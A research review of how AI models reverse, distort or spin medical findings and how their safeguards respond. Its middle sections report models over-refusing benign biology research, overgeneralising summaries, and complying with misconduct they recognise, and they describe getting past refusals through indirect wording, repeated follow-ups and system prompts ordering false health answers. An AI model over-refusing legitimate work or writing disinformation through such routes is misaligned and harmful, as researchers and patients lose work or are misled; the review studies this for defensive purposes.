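The six models succeeded in only 228 of 900 attempts (25.3%). MedGemma 27B, a medical model from Google, succeeded in 63.3% of its attempts, while the other five averaged about 18%. These figures are approximate because GPT-4o mini, one of the six, judged how realistic most of the changes were, including many of its own, and no clinician checked its judgments. But they suggest that a model can be poor at reasoning about what would change a medical conclusion and still write the opposite conclusion fluently, which is all a false abstract requires.

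### Where the rewriting goes wrong

An early attempt to reverse a medical conclusion with a language model only partly succeeded. In *AI-generated research paper fabrication and plagiarism in the scientific community* (*Patterns*, 2023), Elali and Rachid first had ChatGPT invent a study of two drugs for rheumatoid arthritis, in which 75.1% of patients on tofacitinib went into remission, compared with 62.7% on methotrexate. They then asked ChatGPT to reword the conclusion in favor of methotrexate.

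ChatGPT kept the original conclusion, including the statement that tofacitinib worked better, and added a sentence. It described methotrexate as more cost-effective, which was consistent with the invented prices, and suggested that it "may be more effective than tofacitinib" in the long term, for which the study had no data. Elali and Rachid took this as evidence that people can easily falsify results to support any claim. Their example shows that ChatGPT went along with the request, but it is weaker evidence than they suggest because the new conclusion contradicted itself. A careful reader would have noticed this, although someone reading quickly might have remembered only the last sentence.

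Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, tested whether people and models could tell a real neuroscience abstract from one with altered results. Experts altered 200 abstracts, and GPT-4 altered another 100. Both had to change the main result, leave the background and methods alone, and keep the abstract consistent with itself.

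GPT-4 kept making the same mistakes. Some of its changes contradicted the abstract's conclusion or one another. Sometimes it reversed one statement of a result but missed another statement of the same result, or changed the opening sentences, which contain general knowledge rather than the study's results. It also altered minor findings that weren't statistically significant and left the main result unchanged. In the norvatrel abstract, the equivalent errors would be reporting more admissions with the drug but still recommending it, or rewriting the inconclusive stroke result but leaving the admissions result unchanged.

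The researchers listed these mistakes in their instructions to GPT-4 and put its output through extensive quality control. They judged the finished set close in quality to the experts' versions, and eight of the 100 abstracts matched an expert's version word for word. That is a good result for a 2023 model, but it applies to the abstracts after quality control, and the researchers don't report how many GPT-4 got right the first time.

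A rewrite can also fail because it doesn't contradict the original. *Contradiction to Consensus* (2026) contains two examples of negated claims from a model made by the French company Mistral. In the first, "A deficiency of vitamin B12 increases homocysteine" (an amino acid in the blood) becomes a claim that a surplus of B12 decreases it, but both could be true. In the second, the claim that low birth weight causes 5% of deaths around the time of birth becomes a claim that 95% of those deaths have other causes, which is the same fact restated. The researchers chose these examples to print, so the rest of the set may well contain more like them.

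A model may also refuse the request. A refusal is easy to notice in a chat window, but in a batch of 10,000 texts it could end up in the dataset in place of a rewrite. Neither Gevers and Daelemans nor Luo and colleagues report how many refusals they received.

### How often a reversal succeeds

No published study appears to have measured how many medical abstracts a model can reverse completely and plausibly without human help. Two studies from 2026 come close, though neither is about medicine.

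In *Scientific capabilities and deployment sustainability of small-scale LLMs in biological wastewater treatment*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used 100 abstracts published between March and June of that year. They had GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, change the findings but keep the background and methods, then edited the altered abstracts by hand. Experts could easily tell the false version from the true one for 16 of the abstracts, so the researchers used only the other 84 in a test.

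Thirty experts in wastewater treatment each compared the original and false versions of ten abstracts. They picked the original about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The experts saw both versions with the altered passages marked, whereas an ordinary reader who comes across a false abstract would have neither the original nor the markings.

The 77% may be a little too high. Xu and colleagues used two of the sixteen unconvincing abstracts to check that people were paying attention, and excluded anyone who got either wrong. This removed 13 of the 43 experts. Some of the 13 were probably careless, but others may have believed an abstract that the researchers considered obviously false.

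The 84 abstracts also can't be used to calculate GLM-5.1's success rate, since they include the researchers' own corrections. *CaseFacts* has a similar limitation. Its annotators kept 177 of 195 false legal claims (91%) as high quality, about the same share as for the true ones, but the model had already rewritten those claims once. Each claim was also a single short statement, whereas an abstract may state its main result three or four times, in words and numbers, and a rewrite has to change every instance.

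The missing success rate would not be hard to estimate, because Gevers and Daelemans planned to release each original text with its false counterpart. Two clinicians could estimate it to within about five percentage points by reading 400 randomly chosen pairs. For each pair, they would record whether the main finding was reversed, whether any statement still contradicted the reversed finding, and whether the result was medically believable. The estimate would apply only to GPT-4 Turbo, which is now nearly three years old. To test current models, researchers would have to generate new rewrites and count the refusals and failures before anyone corrected them.

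## Distortion that nobody asked for

In the experiments described so far, researchers told models to change the findings. Models also change findings when people ask only for a summary. These changes are usually smaller than an inversion, and most make a result sound broader, firmer or more favorable than it was. Anyone who suspects that a distorted summary is deliberate needs to know how often an honest request produces the same error.

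### Summaries that claim more than the study did

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. The originals were 200 abstracts, half of them from leading medical journals and half from multidisciplinary science journals, and 100 full-length clinical articles. The researchers looked for three kinds of broad conclusion, shown here with norvatrel:

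| Type | Original | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Generic (a claim about a whole category, with no "some" or "75%") | Patients in the trial who took norvatrel had fewer admissions | Heart failure patients benefit from norvatrel |
| Present tense | Norvatrel reduced admissions | Norvatrel reduces admissions |
| Recommendation | Norvatrel reduced admissions | Doctors should offer norvatrel |

They called a text "generalised" if it contained at least one such conclusion, and counted a summary as overgeneralising if it was generalised but its source was not. They compared each summary only with its source and didn't judge whether the evidence would have justified the broader claim. A third researcher recoded 100 of the texts without knowing which came from models, and agreement was high (0.79 to 0.95).

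Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 were generalised to begin with. The table shows how many of the models' summaries were:

| Model | Plain request | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| Llama 2 70B | 51 | not tested |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | not tested |
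| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| Claude 2 | 19 | not tested |

Peters and Chin-Yee concluded that six of the ten models exaggerated systematically: both Llama models, GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o, ChatGPT-4.5 and DeepSeek. The result for ChatGPT-4.5 is doubtful, because its P value of 0.047 is above the threshold of 0.025 that the researchers had set to allow for multiple tests. Its count is also almost the same as that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which they left off the list.

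They also report that Llama 3.3 was 39 times more likely than the abstracts to generalise. That figure is a ratio of odds, where the odds are the number of generalised texts divided by the number of restricted ones. The share of generalised texts rose about four and a half times, from 20% to 89%.

In Peters and Chin-Yee's clearest example, the original study concluded that dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, given once a week at either of two doses, controlled blood sugar better than placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. The summary left out the doses and the 26-week period, and added a claim about safety.

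Many of the other changes were smaller, such as "was associated with" becoming "is associated with". Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, tested whether such wording matters by having 432 people and two chatbots rate how widely 18 findings applied. On a five-point scale, the past-tense versions scored 0.36 lower than the generic ones. Readers do interpret generics more broadly, but only slightly, so the number of overgeneralised summaries doesn't show how many readers were badly misled.

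### Human summaries of the same studies

For the 100 full-length articles, Peters and Chin-Yee also had summaries from *NEJM Journal Watch*, in which medical experts describe new studies for other doctors. The experts' summaries were not significantly more likely to generalise than the articles themselves. The odds of generalising were 4.85 times as high in summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in the experts' summaries (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). University press offices have more reason to promote a result, so their summaries might have generalised more than the experts' did.

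ChatGPT-4o did well against other human writers. Cochrane, which publishes reviews of medical evidence, requires a plain-language summary with each review. In *ChatGPT‐4o Compared With Human Researchers in Writing Plain‐Language Summaries for Cochrane Reviews*, Ágústsdóttir, Rosenberg and Baker (2025) had Cochrane editors and laypeople rate summaries of 18 reviews without knowing who had written them. The raters would have submitted 64% of ChatGPT's summaries and 36% of the researchers'. The editors also judged that ChatGPT described the limits of the evidence adequately in 64% of assessments, against 36% for the human versions.

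This result is compatible with the other one. The raters judged quality and didn't count changes in scope, and two of them co-wrote the study. The researchers had also refined a long set of instructions after early versions led ChatGPT to invent content, leave things out or alter the meaning. The study shows that a model can produce summaries that editors prefer to human ones, at least when somebody has put that much work into the instructions.

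In Peters and Chin-Yee's study, a short request for accuracy nearly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion (odds ratio 1.90, 95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the exception. Peters and Chin-Yee compare the effect to people thinking of a pink elephant because they were told not to, but they didn't test this explanation. A simpler possibility is that the request produced longer summaries, which had more room for the one broad sentence that was enough to make a summary count as generalised. The analysis didn't adjust for length.

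### When the abstract already contains spin

A model may also start from an abstract that makes the treatment look better than the trial's results justify. *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models* (Ajdovec, Robnik-Šikonja and Šuster, 2026) cites audits that found spin in 47% to 71% of abstracts from trials that failed to confirm their hypothesis.

In *Caught in the Web of Words*, Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested how 22 models responded to spin. They used 30 pairs of abstracts from an earlier trial on human experts. Each pair described a cancer trial that had found no significant benefit on its main outcome. One abstract had spin, the other used neutral language, and both hid the names of the treatments. In one pair, the version with spin concluded that treatment A was "at least as effective as" its comparator, while the neutral version concluded that it was "not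 more effective".

The models rated from 0 to 10 how likely the treatment was to benefit patients. Spin raised their ratings by 3.38 points on average, compared with 0.71 for the human experts, and it affected every model more than the experts. It may be reasonable to rate the spun and neutral versions somewhat differently, because they didn't always contain the same facts. The neutral version in the example above adds that slightly more patients died on treatment A. But the experts read the same pairs, so this doesn't explain why spin raised the models' ratings so much more.

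Some models were influenced by spin even though they could usually recognise it. When Yun and colleagues asked whether an abstract contained spin, the models were right 67% of the time on average, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right 97% of the time. Even the models that scored above 80% gave spun abstracts a larger boost than the experts did.

The spin also passed into plain-language summaries. All 22 models rewrote the abstracts at a ten-year-old's reading level, and three of them then rated the treatments from these summaries alone. Treatments scored between 2.47 and 4.32 points higher when the summaries came from spun abstracts, depending on which model rated them. No humans rated the summaries, so the size of the effect on patients is unknown. The study also does not show whether the models amplified the spin or only preserved it.

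Yun and colleagues tried several ways to reduce the effect. They repeated the tests on 150 abstracts from orthopaedics, emergency medicine and obesity research, for which GPT-4o wrote the neutral versions. The figures show how far spin raised the average rating of benefit:

| What the researchers asked for | 30 cancer pairs | 150 other pairs |
|---|---|---|
| A rating only | 3.38 | 1.99 |
| A rating, given the model's own earlier verdict on spin | 2.59 | 2.00 |
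| A rating, given the correct verdict on spin | 1.94 | 1.05 |
| A check for spin, then a rating, in one request | 1.14 | a smaller reduction |

Checking for spin first worked best on the cancer trials, though the models were still more easily swayed than the experts. Correctly telling a model whether an abstract contained spin helped in both sets, but a user who already knows this has less need of the model's opinion.

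Giving the model more of the abstract may help too. Koechli, Dennstädt and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Supporting Clear Writing and Detecting Spin*, had OpenAI's o1 judge whether 250 cancer trials had met their main goal. It classified ten failed trials correctly when given the title and full abstract, but as successes when given only the conclusions. Six of those ten conclusions didn't mention the main outcome.

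### Newer models

Developers have since replaced all the models that Peters and Chin-Yee tested and the commercial ones in Yun and colleagues' study. No one appears to have repeated either study on current systems, so the exact percentages describe models from 2025 and earlier. Readers should be wary of titles and abstracts that turn such results into statements about AI in general, which is the kind of overgeneralisation Peters and Chin-Yee counted. *Frontier Lag* (2026) estimates that 52.5% of abstracts in AI evaluation research do this.

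The closest thing to a replication is the work of Belem and colleagues, who measured changes in certainty, not scope. Models rewrote single sentences from research papers as news and paraphrased sentences from radiology reports. These are the results for the largest or newest model they tested from each company:

| Model | News: certainty changed | News: certainty raised | Radiology: certainty changed | Radiology: certainty raised |
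|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46.1% | 15.1% | 19.0% | 16.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.7% | 31.7% | 27.4% | 17.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 69.5% | 49.9% | 18.6% | 15.5% |

All three models made radiology sentences more certain far more often than less certain. In the news task, when GPT-5.4 changed the certainty of a finding, it usually lowered it. Another model judged the changes, and it agreed with the consensus of human raters better than the average rater did. By the same measure, journalists' versions of the findings changed certainty 23.9% of the time, although the journalists may have been working from more than one sentence.

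Two of the remedies had different effects in this study than in Peters and Chin-Yee's. Instructions to preserve meaning, add nothing and keep the original certainty cut the share of distorted paraphrases of research findings from 50.6% to 40.1%. Setting the temperature (which controls how random a model's word choices are) to zero made certainty distortion worse, whereas in Peters and Chin-Yee's study it cut the odds of a generalised conclusion by 76%. The two teams measured different things on different models, so neither remedy is a dependable fix.

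Other recent work gives little reason to assume the problem has gone away. In *Faithful by Design* (2026), one annotator scored 51 pairs of clinical trial summaries written by three models. Factual accuracy averaged 2.29 out of 3, because the numbers were often imprecise or wrong. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026) tested six leading systems on research questions that nobody had yet studied. GPT-6 Astra recognised 98% of them as unstudied but said so plainly in only about 8% of its answers. Across 22 models, the more capable ones judged the questions more accurately but had larger gaps between what they recognised and what they said plainly. The questions were not specifically medical, but the pattern resembles the one with spin, in that a model can identify a problem when asked about it and still leave it out of an ordinary answer.

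### Small changes that add up

A finding may pass through several rewrites before it reaches a patient. One model might shorten an abstract for a newsletter, another might turn the newsletter into a web page, and a chatbot might summarise the page. Belem and colleagues simulated part of this by having models paraphrase their own output five times. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the share of radiology sentences that had become more certain than the original rose from 20% after one paraphrase to 40% after five. The share that had become less certain stayed roughly the same, so the errors didn't cancel out. For findings from research papers, most of the change came in the first paraphrase, after which it levelled off.

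Repeated translation also degrades text. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) found that longer chains of translations did more damage, and that adding languages or models often made it worse.

The accumulation of distortion has therefore been measured for certainty in radiology sentences. It is an inference that distortion also accumulates in the scope of a trial's findings, or over a chain from abstract to newsletter to chatbot. The inference is plausible because a model that receives "norvatrel reduces admissions in adults" can't restore the missing detail that the adults had heart failure unless it looks up the trial. But the results for research papers show that distortion doesn't always keep growing.

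### What a distorted summary shows about intent

Because these errors are so common, a distorted summary is weak evidence that anyone meant to deceive. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 1 in 100 summaries comes from someone trying to exaggerate, and that all of those overgeneralise. On a plain request, ChatGPT-4o overgeneralised 48 of the 100 medical abstracts. At that rate, 10,000 summaries would include 100 deliberate exaggerations and about 4,750 accidental ones, so an overgeneralised summary would have only a 2% chance of being deliberate. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, when asked for accuracy, overgeneralised 8 in 100, which would raise the chance to about 11%.

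The person who supplied the text may not have intended any distortion either. Ajdovec and colleagues note that spin in a paper can come from negligence as well as a wish to mislead.

A reversed finding is probably stronger evidence, because widening a population or dropping a "may" can't turn a benefit into a harm. But none of these studies counted how often an honest request produces a reversal, so the same calculation isn't possible. A model could also reverse a finding by accident. In two of the ten trials that o1 misjudged, the conclusion said that one treatment was better but didn't make clear that this treatment was the comparator. Koechli and colleagues think the model mistook the better treatment for the one being tested, which is the same error as swapping the trial's arms.

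The text is weaker evidence of intent than the instruction the person gave the model or signs that they knew about the error when they published it. Investigators who know which model wrote a summary could also ask it repeatedly for a plain summary of the original abstract. If the error keeps coming back, the model can make it without being asked to. If the error doesn't appear in 50 attempts, the model's true rate of making it under those conditions is probably below 6%, and an innocent explanation becomes less plausible.

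## When models refuse and when they comply

Someone who wants a model to reverse a finding usually has to ask it to, which gives the company that runs the model a chance to block the request. Whether the request succeeds depends on the model, the wording and how well known the finding is.

### Refusals, filters and account checks

A model may decline a request because its developers trained it to turn some requests down. That tendency is part of the model's parameters, so copies of the model have it too. A company can also add filters, which are separate programs that screen requests before the model receives them or answers before the user sees them. The company can review an account's requests over days or weeks, and warn or ban the customer.

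Outsiders can rarely tell which of these safeguards stopped a request, but Menz, Kuderer and colleagues (2024) distinguished two of them in *Current safeguards, risk mitigation, and transparency measures of large language models*. In September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote false health articles for them through ChatGPT but refused through Microsoft's Copilot. The model was the same, so Copilot probably had extra filters. Claude 2 refused both on Anthropic's own site and on Poe, a site that offers models from many companies. Meta's Llama 2 complied on Poe, so Claude's refusals probably came from the model itself.

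A filter can catch only the falsehoods it has enough information to detect. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, researchers had one model use its general knowledge to check medical text for false or dangerous claims and pass its verdict to a second model. Such a filter should be able to catch the claim that sunscreen causes skin cancer, but it can't determine whether norvatrel raised or lowered hospital admissions without the original abstract. A user who requests a rewrite has to supply that abstract, so a filter could compare the two versions. It would still have to decide whether the user had a good reason for wanting the false one.

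### Tests with well-known health myths

Menz and colleagues asked five chatbots for blog posts claiming that sunscreen causes skin cancer or that an alkaline diet cures cancer. Each chatbot received 40 direct requests. ChatGPT wrote all 40 posts, Google's Bard wrote 37 and Llama 2 wrote 36. Copilot and Claude 2 wrote none, even after 80 more requests that the researchers worded indirectly.

Twelve weeks later, Copilot wrote the same posts on a direct request. The researchers couldn't find out whether Microsoft had removed the safeguard deliberately. They also reported the false articles to the developers of the three chatbots that had complied from the start, but none confirmed receiving the report. A later review, *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, cites the Copilot result and argues that safeguards need regular retesting.

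Members of the same group then tested misuse through system prompts, the standing instructions that a business can give a chatbot it builds on someone else's model. Patients using the chatbot can't see these instructions. In *Assessing the System-Instruction Vulnerabilities of Large Language Models*, Modi, Menz and colleagues (2025) used system prompts to tell five models to answer health questions falsely and in a scientific tone. They put ten questions to each model twice, and 88 of the 100 answers were disinformation. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.2 and Grok Beta gave false answers every time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 8 of 20. Ashley Hopkins, the senior author, stressed in a Cyprus Mail report that the models don't normally behave this way.

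In November 2025, the group returned to direct tests of consumer chatbots. Modi, Alex and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Sectional Evaluation of Medical Disinformation Safeguards in Consumer-Facing Large Language Model Platforms*, sent 90 requests to each of six platforms. The requests covered six myths, including the two about cancer from 2023 and the claim that vaccines cause autism. Thirty were direct and 60 were indirectly worded, in two styles. The table shows how many produced disinformation:

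| Platform (model) | Direct (of 30) | Indirect, first style (of 30) | Indirect, second style (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude (Sonnet 4.5) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini (3.0 Pro) | 0 | 30 | 28 |
| Copilot (GPT-5) | 14 | 21 | 25 |
| Grok (Grok 4) | 19 | 10 | 25 |
| Meta AI (Llama 4) | 14 | 28 | 24 |

In a test that used only direct requests, Gemini would have rated as highly as Claude and ChatGPT. But indirect wording didn't always elicit more disinformation. Grok produced it for 63% of direct requests and 58% of indirect ones.

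ChatGPT went from writing every post in 2023 to writing none in 2025, but the researchers had also changed what they counted. In 2023, Menz and colleagues counted all 40 of ChatGPT's posts, although 37 carried a disclaimer. In 2025, an answer with a clear warning that its content was inaccurate no longer counted as disinformation. This change probably explains little of the improvement, because the 2026 paper describes ChatGPT's answers as consistent refusals. The same paper presents Copilot as having worsened since 2023, but Copilot's safeguard had already failed by December of that year.

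Yang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards*, ran a similar test on seven models in February and March 2025. They chose one misleading claim for each of 14 medical specialties and made 50 requests to each model, so most claims came up several times. If a model refused, they followed up with as many as three indirectly worded requests. These are the results for the two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and for the model that refused most:

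| Model | Complied with the direct request | Complied by the last request |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 12 of 50 | 49 of 50 |
| GPT-4o with reasoning (Copilot) | 19 of 50 | 35 of 50 |

DeepSeek's models refused more of the direct requests than Copilot did, but almost always complied eventually. Across all seven models, 126 of the 350 requests succeeded on the first attempt, 174 succeeded on a later attempt and 50 never succeeded. Some of the resulting texts were not clearly false, because the requested claims included some that doctors still debate, such as whether coffee is bad for the heart.

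### Requests to rewrite a genuine text

Most of these tests asked models to write well-known myths. A model's training text is full of statements that vaccines don't cause autism, and developers know that people will ask for the opposite. Someone who asks a model to reverse the norvatrel abstract supplies a genuine text about a result the model may never have encountered, and doesn't have to say what the reversed version is for. A model's refusal to write that sunscreen causes cancer is therefore weak evidence that it would refuse to reverse the abstract.

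No published study appears to have given current models real medical abstracts, asked them to reverse the findings and counted the refusals. The closest test is in *Can LLM-Generated Misinformation Be Detected?* (Chen and Shu, 2023), which tried several kinds of request on ChatGPT, 100 times each. ChatGPT complied with 5% of open requests for misinformation and 9% of requests that also named a subject and type. It complied with 87% of requests that supplied a passage and asked for a misleading version, which Chen and Shu found surprising because these requests openly used the word "misinformation". The test used GPT-3.5, which is long out of date, and recorded only whether ChatGPT refused, so some of the rewrites may have been poor.

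*SciIntBench* (Meguimtsop, Pacheco and Acuna, 2026) provides newer evidence on research misconduct in general. It tested sixteen models on 270 scenarios, some of them biomedical, in which a researcher asks for improper help. Each scenario came in four versions, ranging from openly improper to close to ordinary research work. The models refused 79.4% of the most open requests and 28.3% of the least open. Newer models generally refused more often, but the gap between the most and least open requests remained.

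Models sometimes comply with requests that they can identify as misconduct. *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests* (Meguimtsop and Acuna, 2026) asked eight models whether carrying out each request would be misconduct. The models answered yes for 91% of the least open requests, but in separate conversations they refused only about a third of them. GPT-4o carried out 72.5% of all the improper requests it had identified as misconduct, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out 5.9%. The models also labelled about a quarter of the legitimate requests as misconduct, so the 91% may partly reflect a tendency to answer yes. Even so, the result suggests that teaching models to recognise improper requests would not be enough to stop them from complying.

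Models that refuse to write health myths may still write other false claims. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) asked ten models to write posts supporting 540 false claims. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 13 times, Claude Opus 5 refused three times and the other eight models never refused. Both Claude models are newer than the one that refused all 90 requests from Modi and colleagues. Many false claims are harmless, so a low refusal rate isn't necessarily a failure, but it suggests that Claude's refusals on vaccines and sunscreen don't extend to false claims in general.

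Together, these studies make it likely that many current models would reverse an obscure abstract for a user who gave no reason. How many would, and how often, is unknown. Researchers could find out by asking each model to reverse the same 100 abstracts, once with no stated purpose, once with an honest purpose and once with a deceptive one, and counting the refusals.

### What developers' policies prohibit

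Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to everyone who submits text to its products, including businesses that build on Claude and their customers. Its stated aim is to prevent uses that create or contribute to real-world harm. An earlier Anthropic policy, still on the company's website, addresses this subject more directly by prohibiting "false or misleading information related to medical, health or science issues". OpenAI's *Usage policies*, as of November 2025, prohibit using its services to manipulate or deceive people, and give academic dishonesty and deceit as examples.

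The two rules could treat the same request differently. A teacher who has a model reverse an abstract for a class exercise isn't deceiving anyone, so OpenAI's rule doesn't seem to apply. The clause in Anthropic's older policy is about whether the information is false, so a strict reader could apply it to the teacher.

Companies enforce these rules partly through accounts. Another older Anthropic policy lists the possible penalties as a warning, a change to the user's safety settings or suspension. According to *Anthropic Usage Policy* (2026), an entry on the policy-tracking site ConductAtlas, a dedicated team monitors use and can also slow or permanently end a customer's access. Account checks can reveal a pattern that no single request would show. But 10,000 requests for reversed abstracts from one account might look much the same whether they came from a propaganda operation or from researchers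 like Gevers and Daelemans.

### Who needs reversed findings

Reversed findings can be used for good or ill. Teachers can give students an altered abstract and ask them to find the mistake. Testers can use one to see whether a medical search tool repeats the error. Fact-checking researchers need false claims in bulk. *Med-V1* (2026), for example, used a model to write claims that a given article refutes, as one step in building a public collection of about 1.5 million pairs of claims and articles.

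Refusals can hinder research meant to make models safer. Meguimtsop and Acuna wanted to learn which features of an improper request make models refuse it, so they asked Claude Fable 5.1 to rewrite 200 of their test requests. It refused to rewrite 40 of them.

Cautious models can also refuse a lot of legitimate work in ordinary biology. In *RefusalBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 refused 91.7% of the time when asked research questions that the researchers had classified as benign, though there were only 12 questions, each asked five times. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) reports that Fable 5 refused between 8.0% and 99.4% of questions, depending on the test, and that two earlier Claude models showed no such pattern. Neither study involved rewriting abstracts.

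A milder safeguard may lead models to refuse fewer legitimate requests. Meguimtsop and Acuna gave models a standing reminder of ten principles of research integrity, which raised refusals of improper requests from 58% to 86% and of legitimate requests from 2% to 4%. Telling the models to assess each request before responding had a similar effect, with refusal rates of 87% for improper requests and 6% for legitimate ones.

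When most users are honest, even a small rise in the refusal rate for legitimate requests affects many people. Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 requests for help with research writing are improper. At the rates in the study, the reminder would stop 28 more improper requests but also block about 2,000 more legitimate ones. The second number would probably be lower in practice, because the researchers deliberately made the legitimate requests in their test ambiguous. Whether the reminder is worth using depends on how much harm the 28 improper requests would do, and nobody has measured that for reversed abstracts.

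### Refusing or labelling

A model doesn't have to choose between refusing and handing over a clean falsehood. It can write the text and label it as false. Kanke (2026), in *DeflectBench*, measured how often models do something similar with misleading arguments. Four models received requests to answer 80 claims by dodging the point, for instance by attacking the person who made the claim. Kanke counted an answer as labelled if it named the trick it was using:

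| Model | Refused | Complied with a label | Complied with no label or disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.3% | 51.2% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.8% | 33.0% | 14.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.3% | 19.3% | 79.9% |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.1% | 31.4% | 68.9% |

Claude and GPT-5.5 refused about equally often, but GPT-5.5 wrote unmarked manipulation more than 40 times as often as Claude, a difference that a test recording only refusals would miss. The wording of the request mattered far more than the claim. When the user openly said they wanted to manipulate people, GPT-5.5 refused 99.9% of the time and Claude 66.2%, but DeepSeek refused only 1.1% and Grok 0.1%. Two other AI models scored the answers and usually agreed, but no human checked the scores.

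Labels work well for honest users. A teacher who asks for a false finding as a class exercise still gets it, and a colleague who opens the file later can see that the finding is false. But labels do little to stop dishonest users, who can delete them. Menz and colleagues noticed that the disclaimers in 2023 came after the references, where they were easy to spot and remove. Kanke didn't test whether labels reduce the harm from misleading text. Even a label required by law might disclose only that AI wrote the text, which wouldn't help readers tell a distorted finding from a faithful paraphrase.

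Researchers building a dataset need to put the label in a separate column, because a warning inside the text would give away the answer to a fact-checking program. They also need to know when a model hasn't done what they asked. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) describes models that are given a document containing a false claim and soften it, add a correction or state the opposite, rather than repeating it or refusing. In a set of deliberately false abstracts, a silent correction would leave a true finding labeled "false", while an open refusal is easier to find and remove.

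For most requests with no sign of bad intent, labelling the output seems better than refusing. It keeps the text available for teaching and testing, and a determined user who was refused would just go to another model. Refusal makes more sense when the user has said they want to deceive people, or wants a reversed finding about a real treatment in a form ready to publish. Teachers can often avoid the problem by using an invented drug, because a false finding about it won't lead any patient to stop treatment. Researchers who build fact-checking programs can't do this, because their programs have to work on real papers.

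### Training models on labelled falsehoods

Reversed claims might also help make models safer. In a commentary in *The Lancet Digital Health*, the psychologists Sander van der Linden and Yara Kyrychenko propose "immunising" models against medical misinformation. According to HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren’t immune to medical misinformation*, developers would train a model on false health claims while a system prompt instructed it to produce misinformation. The model should then associate such claims with that instruction and, without it, be more likely to tell the truth or challenge a false claim.

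The idea is plausible for myths that recur in much the same form, but harder to apply to obscure findings. Learning that "alkaline diets cure cancer" is false teaches a model nothing about norvatrel, and the model can't use style to tell a reversed abstract from a true one. The training could also make a model better at writing misinformation when someone gives it the instruction. A company can block that instruction on its own service, but not on a copy of the model run by someone else.

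### Why refusals bind open-weight models least

An open-weight model's trained refusals may be its only safeguard, because a downloaded copy runs without the developer's filters or account checks. A licence can prohibit deception, but the developer may never learn that someone has broken it. Users can also alter the model's parameters or download a version that someone else has altered. The Cyprus Mail notes that some developers advertise "uncensored" models.

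A local copy of a model lets a hospital keep patient records on its own computers. Yang and colleagues report that more than 820 hospitals in China had deployed DeepSeek by May 2025. The researchers tested DeepSeek's online service, so their results don't show how the hospitals' copies behave. A hospital that runs its own copy has to provide its own filters and checks.

A standing reminder about research integrity can make models refuse more of the least overt requests, though the effect varies by model. In Meguimtsop and Acuna's study, telling the models to assess each request first raised refusals of these requests from 8.5% to 86% for DeepSeek-V3.2, from 5.6% to 31.1% for Llama 4 Maverick, and from 4.1% to 44.8% for Qwen 2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. But whoever runs the model writes its standing instructions. A hospital can use them to stop a careless employee,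 while someone who downloads a model to falsify research will leave them out.

Closed models can comply too. Grok 4 and Copilot both ran under their companies' control in November 2025, and both wrote health myths on request. The companies could have added a filter the next day. Meta could have done the same for Meta AI, but not for the copies of Llama that people had already downloaded.

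## Whether patients, students and doctors notice

When a model reverses a finding instead of refusing, readers have the next chance to catch the error. Many studies have tested readers, but some asked whether a machine had written a text, some whether its claims were true, and some what people would do after reading it. Recognising machine-written text is different from recognising false claims, because a chatbot can summarise the norvatrel trial correctly and a person can reverse the abstract by hand. A doctor may also doubt a claim but act on it anyway because there is no time to check.

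### Recognising AI writing

*Confidence without consensus* (Hack, Resnik and colleagues, 2026) cites an early experiment as evidence that readers could detect AI-written abstracts with reasonable but imperfect accuracy. For the experiment, researchers had ChatGPT make up abstracts for 50 real medical papers, mainly from their titles, in December 2022, a few weeks after its release. Four members of the team, who knew they would see a mixture, recognised 68% of the made-up abstracts and wrongly flagged 14% of the real ones. They described the abstracts they suspected as vague and formulaic.

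Hack and colleagues ran a harder test with newer models. They took 15 published urology studies and had three models write a new abstract for each from the text of the paper. Eight urologists then read all 60 abstracts, including the original human ones, without knowing which was which. This is how often they judged each author's abstracts to be the work of AI, leaving out the few "unsure" answers:

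| Who wrote the abstract | Judged AI-written |
|---|---|
| The studies' human authors | 37.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 56.8% |

The eight urologists suspected Claude's abstracts of being AI-written barely more often than the human ones. They were somewhat better at recognising GPT-5.5's, so how well people recognise AI writing depends on the model. Confident reviewers were no more accurate than hesitant ones, and the reviewers agreed with one another no more than expected by chance. Only one was a senior specialist, so more experienced readers might do better.

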